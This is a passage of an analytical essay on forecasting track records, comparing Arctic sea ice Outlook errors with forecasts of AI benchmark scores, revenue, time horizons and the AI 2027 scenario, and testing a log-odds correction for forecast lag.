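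The forecasts roughly followed the smoothing rule, in which a forecaster corrects a fraction $\alpha$ of each error. The median forecast fell by 0.3 million square kilometers after the surprise of 0.8 million in 2012, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.4. After the rebound it rose by 0.6 million, or 46% of the miss, and the following year it again closed half the gap. Corrections of this size help if a surprise lasts, but most of the 2012 surprise didn't last, because a storm in one August barely helps predict the weather a year later.

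Hamilton and Stroeve found the same habit throughout 2008–2015. The previous September's extent accounted for 90% of the variation in the July medians, while the extent entrants were forecasting accounted for only 5%. People in laboratory experiments also give too much weight to the last value of a noisy series.

The entrants of 2013 also had a physical reason to expect another low, because the Arctic had lost a lot of thick old ice. Stroeve, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) tested this reasoning in *Predicting September sea ice*. Over 1979–2013, the share of new ice in March had a correlation of −0.75 with September extent, but the correlation almost vanished once they removed the long-term trends from both series. Two quantities that each change steadily for decades will look closely related even if one is useless for forecasting the other's next change.

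The entrants' stated ranges were also too narrow for these years. The outcome fell outside 11 of the 15 ranges given in July 2012 and 13 of the 16 given in July 2013. Some of the ranges covered only one standard deviation, which should miss about a third of the time, but 24 of the 31 missed. All the ranges for one year depend on the same weather, though, so the misses reflect two bad summers rather than 31 separate failures. A partner project on drifting ice provides better evidence of overconfidence. ARCUS's *Outlook Report* for 2023 describes the project's forecasts of where six buoys on the ice would end up. Areas that should have contained a buoy 90% of the time did so 36–73% of the time for five of the buoys and never for the sixth.

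### Every season since 2009

The table gives the median forecast and the measured September average in millions of square kilometres. Most figures come from the Met Office's *Arctic sea ice forecasts*, which uses June medians. The 2009 median is from July.

| Year | Median forecast | Measured | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 0.8 too low |
| 2010 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 too high |
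| 2011 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.1 too high |
| 2012 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.8 too high |
| 2013 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 1.3 too low |
| 2014 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 0.6 too low |
| 2015 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 too high |
| 2016 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 0.4 too low |
| 2017 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 too low |
| 2018 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 0.1 too low |
| 2019 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 0.1 too high |
| 2020 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 0.3 too high |
| 2021 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 0.5 too low |
| 2022 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 0.2 too low |
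| 2023 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 too high |
| 2024 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 0.1 too high |
| 2025 | 4.35 | at least 4.6 | at least 0.25 too low |
| 2026 | 4.45 | at least 4.6 | at least 0.15 too low |

For 2025 and 2026, the measured column uses the lowest daily extent, which NASA puts at 4.6 million in both years. The September average can't be lower than that, so any error in the column is an understatement. The 2025 median comes from Bushuk (2025), in *Sea Ice Outlook Monthly Report*. For 2026, the Met Office's *Briefing on Arctic and Antarctic sea ice* (2026) gives a June median of 4.83 million, which includes 0.38 million added to match a different ice index. The table subtracts that 0.38 million. In 2008, the contest's first year, the measured extent of 4.72 million fell well inside the middle half of the July forecasts.

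The table shows no sign of lag. The median forecast was too low in ten years and too high in eight. The direction of the error changed from one year to the next eight times out of seventeen, about as often as in a series of coin tosses. Over 2009–2024 the forecasts were 0.14 million square kilometres too low on average, with a standard error of about 0.13 million. They may have slightly overshot the decline, but the difference could easily be chance, and without 2013 the average shrinks to 0.06 million.

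Forecasters also seem to react less to the previous year's value than they used to. Since 2016 the median forecast has stayed between 4.3 and 4.6 million square kilometers. After the ice reached a low of 4.0 million in 2020, the median forecast for 2021 rose slightly.

However, the contest has run mostly during the long pause in ice loss, when responding slowly adds little error. Suppose forecasters correct 40% of each error and make no other allowance for a trend. At the recent rate of loss, about 0.03 million square kilometres a year, their forecasts would settle about 0.03/0.4, or less than 0.1 million square kilometres, too high, which is too little to notice among errors of half a million. At the steepest 20-year rate, about 0.14 million a year, they would settle 0.35 million too high and would look clearly biased. Had the Outlook started in the 1990s, the same habits might have produced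 a long run of forecasts that were too high.

### Methods, and a test in hindsight

Hamilton and Stroeve also compared methods, using 484 forecasts from the first eight years and allowing for differences between years and months. The median error was 0.15 million square kilometres smaller for statistical entries than for judgement-based ones, and 0.17 million smaller for entries from models that include the atmosphere. When they left out 55 entries from the general public, these advantages shrank to 0.10 and 0.13 million and were no longer statistically significant.

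Errors depended much more on the year than on the method. Whatever the method, they were about 0.7 million square kilometres larger in 2013 than in 2014. No approach did well in both extreme years, 2012 and 2013. In July 2012 the statistical entries came closer to the observed extent, with a median of 4.35 million square kilometres against 4.7 million for the models. In July 2013 the models came closer, with a median of 4.35 million against 3.9 million for the statistical entries.

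The methods look considerably better in tests on past years. In *Predicting September Arctic Sea Ice*, Bushuk, Ali and colleagues (2024) collected forecasts for 2001–2020 from 17 statistical and 17 physical models, all made retrospectively from conditions on fixed dates. They removed the straight-line trend so that a model couldn't score well just by predicting a steady decline. The median forecast from 1 June had a correlation of 0.79 with the measured departures from that trend, so it accounted for about 62% of their variation. The correlation rose to 0.86 from 1 July, 0.92 from 1 August and 0.99 from 1 September.

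Statistical and physical models predicted the Arctic total about equally well, but physical models were better for particular regions. The models improved most on simple reference forecasts in extreme years, including 2012, when the forecasts made at the time were far off.

Part of this gap may be real progress, since some of the models are newer than 2012. But a modeller who already knows about 2012 can, even without meaning to, keep the version that handles that year well. Blanchard-Wrigglesworth and colleagues found that the Outlook's live forecasts were less skilful than people had expected from such retrospective tests. Correlation also ignores constant error, so a model that was half a million square kilometres too low every year could still have a perfect correlation of 1.

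Hamilton and Stroeve were surprised that accuracy hadn't improved over eight years, and suggested that thinner ice had become more sensitive to summer weather. Bushuk and colleagues found no clear trend in errors over time, which makes it less likely that the ice has become harder to predict. Entrants have, however, improved at forecasting where the ice will be. In 2023, 17 of the 22 maps submitted from June to August beat a map based on past trends, the highest share in ten years.

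### The Antarctic record of 2023

The Outlook also accepts forecasts for the Antarctic, where the ice is near its largest extent in September, at the end of winter. The extent averaged 16.8 million square kilometres in September 2023, and that winter's maximum was over a million square kilometres below the previous record low. ARCUS found that the median forecast was well above the measured extent in every monthly report, although a few entries in August and September were at or below it.

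Most entrants correctly expected less ice than usual and did better than a forecast of average conditions, but they underestimated the shortfall. Antarctic ice had not been declining steadily, so this error was not a lag behind a steady trend, though it looks like one. The ice had grown slightly until about 2015 and has been mostly low since 2016. Also, even if forecasters are unbiased over many years, their median forecast will nearly always be too moderate in a year that sets an extreme record.

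In 2023, the June median forecast for the whole Arctic was only 0.19 million square kilometres too high, but this hid a larger error for the seas around Alaska. The median forecast there was 0.56 million and the measured extent was 0.20 million, so the error was nearly twice as large in a small part of the ocean. Forecasts for the other regions must have been too low on balance, unless the few teams that submitted Alaskan figures were unusual.

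### Three months and thirty years

The Outlook avoids several problems that make other forecasting records hard to interpret. Entrants can't drop a failed forecast, and nobody can select only the successes afterwards. Each forecast covers one summer, and the next round begins after that summer ends, so the eighteen seasons are much closer to separate tests than twenty overlapping editions of a solar outlook are. Because forecasts are scored every year, habits such as shifting each forecast toward the latest value show up within a few seasons.

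The contest can't show whether forecasters understand the long-term decline in sea ice, because that decline hardly affects the ice over a few months. Two scientists could both forecast 4.5 million square kilometres for next September, even if one expects the summer ice to vanish by 2040 and the other expects it to last the century. Their long-term forecasts would differ mainly because they assume different things about greenhouse gases and how the ice responds, and neither assumption makes much difference to a forecast three months ahead.

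Suppose a forecaster underestimates the yearly loss by 0.05 million square kilometres but starts each year from up-to-date measurements. The mistake makes each forecast only 0.05 million too high, while weather adds an error of about half a million in either direction. After 30 years without updating, the same mistake would make the forecast 1.5 million too high, a third of the ice that now remains in September. The Outlook would have to run for about 400 years to reveal the mistake from yearly forecasts alone, if detection requires an average error at least twice its standard error.

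## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on *benchmarks*, the tests researchers use to compare them. The errors were very large in 2021 and much smaller by 2025. Forecasts of some other quantities, such as computing power and public concern about AI, have often been too high. Events have also moved more slowly than in the best-known scenario of 2025. No AI forecasting contest has a record as long as the Sea Ice Outlook's eighteen seasons, and most of the AI forecasts scored so far were for dates less than three years ahead.

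### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants forecast the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The table shows the first round.

| Benchmark | What the system has to do | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
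|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve contest problems for secondary-school students | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in short videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classify images that someone has altered to mislead it | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best system in 2021 had solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected a gain of about 6 percentage points in nine or ten months, but the actual gain was 43 points. They had forecast a MATH score above 50% for 2025, and a system reached that level in 2022. On MMLU, they expected a gain of 13 points from a starting score of 44%, a little over half the actual gain.

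Their ranges were also far too narrow. They thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Hypermind limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but can't explain the one on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 MATH score from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters who could enter any range. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would exceed 50.3%.

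The 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline, so the miss would have been smaller if the deadline had been a day earlier. Benchmark scores often jump like this. A score stays low at first, then climbs quickly, and flattens as it approaches 100%. During the climb, a forecaster who is wrong about the timing by a few months can miss by tens of percentage points.

Neither reference forecast would have done better on MATH. The benchmark's creators had reported in early 2021 that accuracy rose very slowly as models got bigger, so extending that trend would probably have given less than 12.7%. The history of other benchmarks was a better guide. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an older language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

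Steinhardt had expected less progress on MATH than the contest's forecasters did. He thought most of his colleagues expected even less, although they hadn't registered forecasts he could check.

The contest is good evidence that people in 2021 underestimated language models, the systems behind chatbots, but weaker evidence about AI in general. MATH and MMLU both test language models, so a single advance could raise both scores. Progress on the altered images was slower than forecast.

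### What researchers expected

Steinhardt did much better the following year. In mid-2022 he forecast MATH and MMLU scores for July 2023. The actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU score at the 66th, both close to the middle. Two outcomes are too few to show that he had become well calibrated, but if his forecasts had still lagged as badly as in 2021, both scores would have landed near the top of his ranges.

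Surveys of researchers cover a wider range of abilities. In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach various milestones. She and her colleagues published the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They hoped that experts could use regular trends in AI performance, like the trends in computer hardware and solar energy. Energy modellers, however, had extended the solar trend badly.

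According to Planned Obsolescence, experts' 2016 forecasts of AI progress were reasonably well calibrated. Game playing and robotics advanced more slowly than the experts had expected, while language and programming advanced faster.

Grace repeated the survey in mid-2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and this time the experts were less accurate. They expected it to take years for AI to write an essay for a high-school history class, or to answer simple factual questions better than an expert with a search engine. Cotra judged that ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 reached both milestones within months. People can disagree about what counts as reaching these milestones, but no reasonable definition would delay them by years.

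### Benchmarks against everything else

People have forecast AI progress on the website Metaculus since 2018. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a tournament there that collected 2,700 predictions in a year on 100 questions about AI research. Predictions on the questions that had resolved by 2020 had an average *Brier score* of 0.146. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who always gave a 62% chance to the correct outcome would score about 0.146, so the forecasters had some knowledge of what would happen, but not a great deal.

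A later Metaculus tournament with prize money allows a better test for lag. Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament's 111 questions in 2019, with lead times from six months to more than six years, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked whether the outcomes fell evenly across the forecast ranges.

Prieto found no bias overall, but this was because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance.

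Some of the non-benchmark questions had little to do with AI progress. Several concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. The benchmark questions measured AI progress more directly, so the pooled result is poor evidence that forecasters anticipated it.

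When forecasters overestimated an outcome, it fell below the 10th percentile of their forecast more often than between the 10th and the 50th. About 70% of the forecasts did better than spreading probability evenly over the allowed range, but the forecasts overall were less accurate than those on other Metaculus topics. Lead time made no clear difference. Metaculus analysed all its AI forecasts and concluded that they clearly beat naive reference forecasts.

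### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants were either experts in one of these fields or *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts from June to October and tried to persuade each other to change them. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

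The table gives the average probabilities that each group assigned to what happened on the AI questions. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school students, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025.

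| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters considered each of the four outcomes unlikely, even though the surprising MATH result came out in the tournament's first month. The experts were closer on every question, but still gave the Olympiad result less than a 10% chance. One unlikely outcome doesn't show that a forecast was wrong. Four look worse, but they count as fewer than four separate failures because all of them depended on language models getting better at reading and reasoning.

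Both groups instead overestimated progress in climate technology, even though they were forecasting only about two years ahead. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

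The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and air capture. Their advantage on AI may therefore come partly from general optimism about technology in their own field. On questions in the experts' fields, the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

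Individual participants beat neither the no-change forecast nor trend extrapolation. The Institute says these simple rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

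This comparison covers bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy as well as AI. It doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad result, and the no-change forecast would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. The Institute also found almost no relation between participants' accuracy and their views about the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100.

Another of the tournament's AI forecasts may be even further off. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost $100–180 million. Cotra replied in 2023 that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader of Planned Obsolescence, citing the tournament's report, noted that the experts had started with much higher estimates and lowered them after discussion with the other participants, which made their forecasts worse if Cotra is right.

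### The survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people for forecasts about AI in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to analyse the answers of 421 respondents. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, so the table gives two starting values where o3 substantially changed the best score. The last column includes only respondents who gave a valid 80% range, between 111 and 149 per question.

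| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
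| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were far better than those of 2021. On RE-Bench, where the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1, the median forecast was almost exactly right. On average, 81% of the forecast ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%.

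The combined forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly the outcome, but this was partly luck. The median of the forecasts made before o3 was about 30% below the final score, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it. Forecasters who had seen the score jump from 2% to 24% within a month or so expected more jumps like it.

The forecast for OSWorld looks less accurate now than when Epoch AI first wrote about it. Epoch AI called it fairly close when the outcome was listed as 66.3%, but later revised that figure to 72.6%. The share of ranges in the table may still depend on the old figure. The benchmark's maintainers also altered most of its tasks in July, and a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web, so scores from the start and end of the year aren't fully comparable.

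The two clearest errors on benchmarks were in opposite directions. Respondents' forecasts for Cybench were 20 points too low. Many of those who explained their forecasts stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend, or thought that companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were 7 points too high. Some respondents pointed out that companies optimise their models for this benchmark, and that scores usually rise quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI considers these good arguments and isn't sure why the score stopped at 81%.

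### Revenue, risk and public opinion

The survey's largest error was in revenue, where the median forecast was barely half the outcome. The survey's starting value of $4.7 billion was too low because it included an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By the end of that year, the three companies' combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $6.4 billion. The forecast also implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Applying the forecast growth to the correct starting value would have given about $22 billion. In percentage terms, the outdated figure and the underestimated growth each account for about half of the error.

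Respondents expected the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem to reach 2%, but it rose only to about 0.6%.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigns to its models in four areas. OpenAI raised three of the levels and abolished the fourth category, persuasion. For the three that rose, the median respondent had given a 60% chance for hacking, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Brier score of these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The low figure for weapons accounts for most of the error, but three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

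The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That could explain why their forecasts did not lag severely, as those of earlier groups had. But within the survey, people who expected such machines later than 2030 forecast the next twelve months of benchmark results slightly better than the others did, though the difference could easily be chance.

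Cotra came third in the survey and made much the same errors as the group. She reports in Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3. She predicted $17 billion in revenue. She had thought that people usually underestimate benchmarks and overestimate usefulness, but in 2025 she overestimated benchmarks and underestimated usefulness.

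Some people expected far too much. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and a forecast that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI model solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. These problems are among the hardest open questions in mathematics. Neither prediction came true. We can learn little from these selected examples about how often forecasters overshoot, but they show that not all forecasts lag behind progress, even among people who follow AI closely.

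### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and soon build systems far more capable than people. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written an earlier scenario in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, some events in the 2021 scenario happened sooner than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. The rise in AI propaganda he predicted didn't happen.

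A scenario is not quite a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, and that the overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Lifland himself expected slower progress. His median date for AI becoming better than the best human programmers was 2030, while in the scenario this happens in March 2027. Slower progress than in the scenario therefore doesn't mean that everyone who wrote it expected too much.

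One measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives each model a set of software tasks and measures or estimates how long an expert would need for each one. It then fits a curve to the model's results and finds the task length at which the success rate falls to 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours, though the model itself may need far less time. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

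In early 2026 the AI Futures Project scored the scenario's predictions for 2025 by dividing the actual pace of change in each quantity by the predicted pace, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives an overall pace of about 0.65, so the scenario overshot, in the sense used for energy and ice.

The accuracy of the individual predictions varied a lot. In the scenario, the SWE-bench Verified score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, so about a fifth of the expected gain occurred. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario.

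The result for the 80% time horizon depends on which curve we use. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's original model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the group's published graph, which contained an error. Comparing progress with the published graph is the stricter test, because readers saw that graph in 2025, but the comparison with the model run is more informative about the model itself.

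The overall score also depends on how it is calculated, so any single number is rough. Averaging over categories gives 0.58 to 0.66, and averaging over individual predictions gives 0.75 or 0.84. The group prefers the lower figures because seven of the fifteen individual predictions concern computing power, which it considers less informative about AI's abilities. That choice is reasonable, and it counts against the group's own forecast.

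One of the lowest scores was for how much AI speeds up AI research. The group had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. METR then ran a randomised trial in which software developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project now estimates that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had assumed for the start of the year. Much of the error therefore came from a wrong starting point, as with the revenue figure in the survey, although this one was too high.

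Progress has since moved closer to the scenario's pace. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that AI systems that program on their own had improved faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months. A new assessment in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from August, estimates that progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The two assessments aren't directly comparable, because the second leaves out older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were far off. The largest remaining error is in public attention to AI, which the survey respondents had also overestimated.

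### Forecasts made for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of over 300 AI experts and 60 superforecasters, along with about 1,400 members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was almost five years earlier than the median expert forecast.

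However, a reader pointed out that the test contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 14% means about two. At the time of the survey, the best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The forecast was clearly too low, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence that experts are five years behind.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by December. It was then just under five hours, and the long-run trend, a doubling in a little over six months, implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She chose a higher figure to allow for a recent speed-up. A few weeks later, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who had since joined METR, called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned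 Obsolescence, 2026) and raised it to over 100 hours. She based the revision on what she had seen AI systems do elsewhere and on the Opus 4.6 estimate, which was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey in April and May that asked the Institute's panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. The paper also reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast and less than half an hour below the other two, with more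 than seven months of the year left.

The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 followed the long-run trend without damping it. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as in that trend, it grows from 1.5 hours on 20 April to about 3.4 hours by the end of December, exactly their median. If the faster recent trend continued and the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about 6.4 hours, and their forecast would lag.

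The forecasters did expect progress to slow sharply in later years. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes about 1.2 doublings. If the horizon reaches eight hours some time in 2030, each doubling will take between two and a half and three years, about four or five times as long as before. The experts' median forecasts for 2026 and 2030 may come from different people, so no single expert necessarily expects this path. But the path resembles the way people in laboratory experiments extend steep curves, though it will prove right if progress does slow down.

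AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on 25 January and has no results yet. One of its questions is about the doubling time of METR's horizons, using data up to 31 December. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a betting market on the same question, gives slightly better than even odds that it will be under four months. These forecasts may be hard to score even once the year is over, because METR had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could already solve 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra doubts that her colleagues can write new tasks quickly enough to measure the best models through the end of the year.

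## Whether past lag justifies correcting AI forecasts

Some people argue that we should correct AI forecasts in advance because forecasts of steadily changing quantities tend to underestimate change, and AI capability is such a quantity. They conclude that today's AI forecasts probably underestimate change too, so we should move predicted dates earlier and predicted scores higher. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser made a version of this argument in 2025.

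Repeated surprises make the argument more persuasive. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), a forecaster reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 far exceeded expectations. Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again, even though the forecaster had already accounted for the first surprise. Under economists' revision test, this would count as underreaction. But the three models came out within a few months of each other, so they are closer to one surprise than to three.

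A larger surprise came in November 2026, when METR reported on eleven weeks of research inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI), the blogger thezvi argues that anyone who had to revise their views a lot must have been making a mistake before. However, METR's range is 1.3 to 3, so its low end matches the top of Greenblatt's. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's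 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Is lag the general rule?

The older record doesn't support a general rule that forecasts lag. Solar forecasts were far too low, but nuclear cost forecasts erred by a similar factor in the other direction, and projections of global temperature were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Where forecasts clearly lagged, we can often find a likely cause in the method, such as assuming that a quantity would stay flat or that costs couldn't fall below a certain level. We should be suspicious of AI forecasts that make the same assumptions.

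A forecaster who already extends the trend at its full rate doesn't have this lag. Some forecasters have since corrected their own forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, for example, raised her time-horizon forecast for the end of 2026 to over 100 hours. A reader who raises that figure further to allow for her earlier error would correct the same error twice.

### A correction on the log-odds scale

If we scale up new forecasts by the same factor that past ones fell short, we quickly get absurd results in percentage points. The forecasters of 2021 expected the best MATH score to rise by 5.8 points, but it rose by 43.4, about 7.5 times as much. Respondents to the survey at the end of 2024 expected the best FrontierMath score to rise from 2% to 40%. Multiplying that rise by 7.5 would give a score of more than 280%.

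*Log-odds* avoid this. If a system solves a share $p$ of the problems, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$\ell(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. The scale has no upper end, so a stretched forecast always stays below 100%. The step from 90% to 99% is also slightly larger on this scale than the step from 50% to 90%, which suits benchmarks whose last few problems are the hardest.

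We can now calculate how much of the actual movement a forecast covered:

$$\text{share covered} = \frac{\ell(\text{forecast}) - \ell(\text{start})}{\ell(\text{outcome}) - \ell(\text{start})}$$

The score on MATH rose from 6.9% to 50.3%, while the forecast was 12.7%. In log-odds, the score rose by 2.61 (from −2.60 to 0.01) and the forecast predicted a rise of 0.67 (to −1.93), or 0.26 of the actual rise. To correct later forecasts for this lag, we would multiply their predicted changes in log-odds by 1/0.26, or about 3.9. But MMLU, in the same contest, gives a share of 0.54 and a multiplier of only about 1.8.

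The table applies both multipliers to the forecasts for 2025. FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified each appear twice, once starting from the best score before o3 and once from the best score after it.

| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Share covered | Stretched 3.9 times | Stretched 1.8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.52 | 98% | 81% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.73 | 99% | 85% |
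| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.99 | over 99.9% | 93% |
| FrontierMath, from o3 | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 | 85% | 56% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.44 | over 99.9% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified, from o3 | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 2.07 | 99% | 95% |

The multiplier from MATH would have turned an almost perfect FrontierMath forecast into a prediction that AI would solve nearly every problem. It would have improved only the Cybench forecast, and only slightly, from 20 points too low to about 16 points too high.

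The milder multiplier gets Cybench almost exactly right, but overshoots OSWorld by about as much as the original forecast undershot it. With this multiplier, the average miss across the four benchmarks stays at about 10 points if the o3 scores are the baseline, but doubles to about 20 if the earlier scores are used. Neither baseline suits every respondent. Epoch AI found that some of the more cautious SWE-bench forecasts started from 55%, probably because the survey's reference figures were not updated until several weeks after it opened.

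### Capacity, capped scores and loosely defined dates

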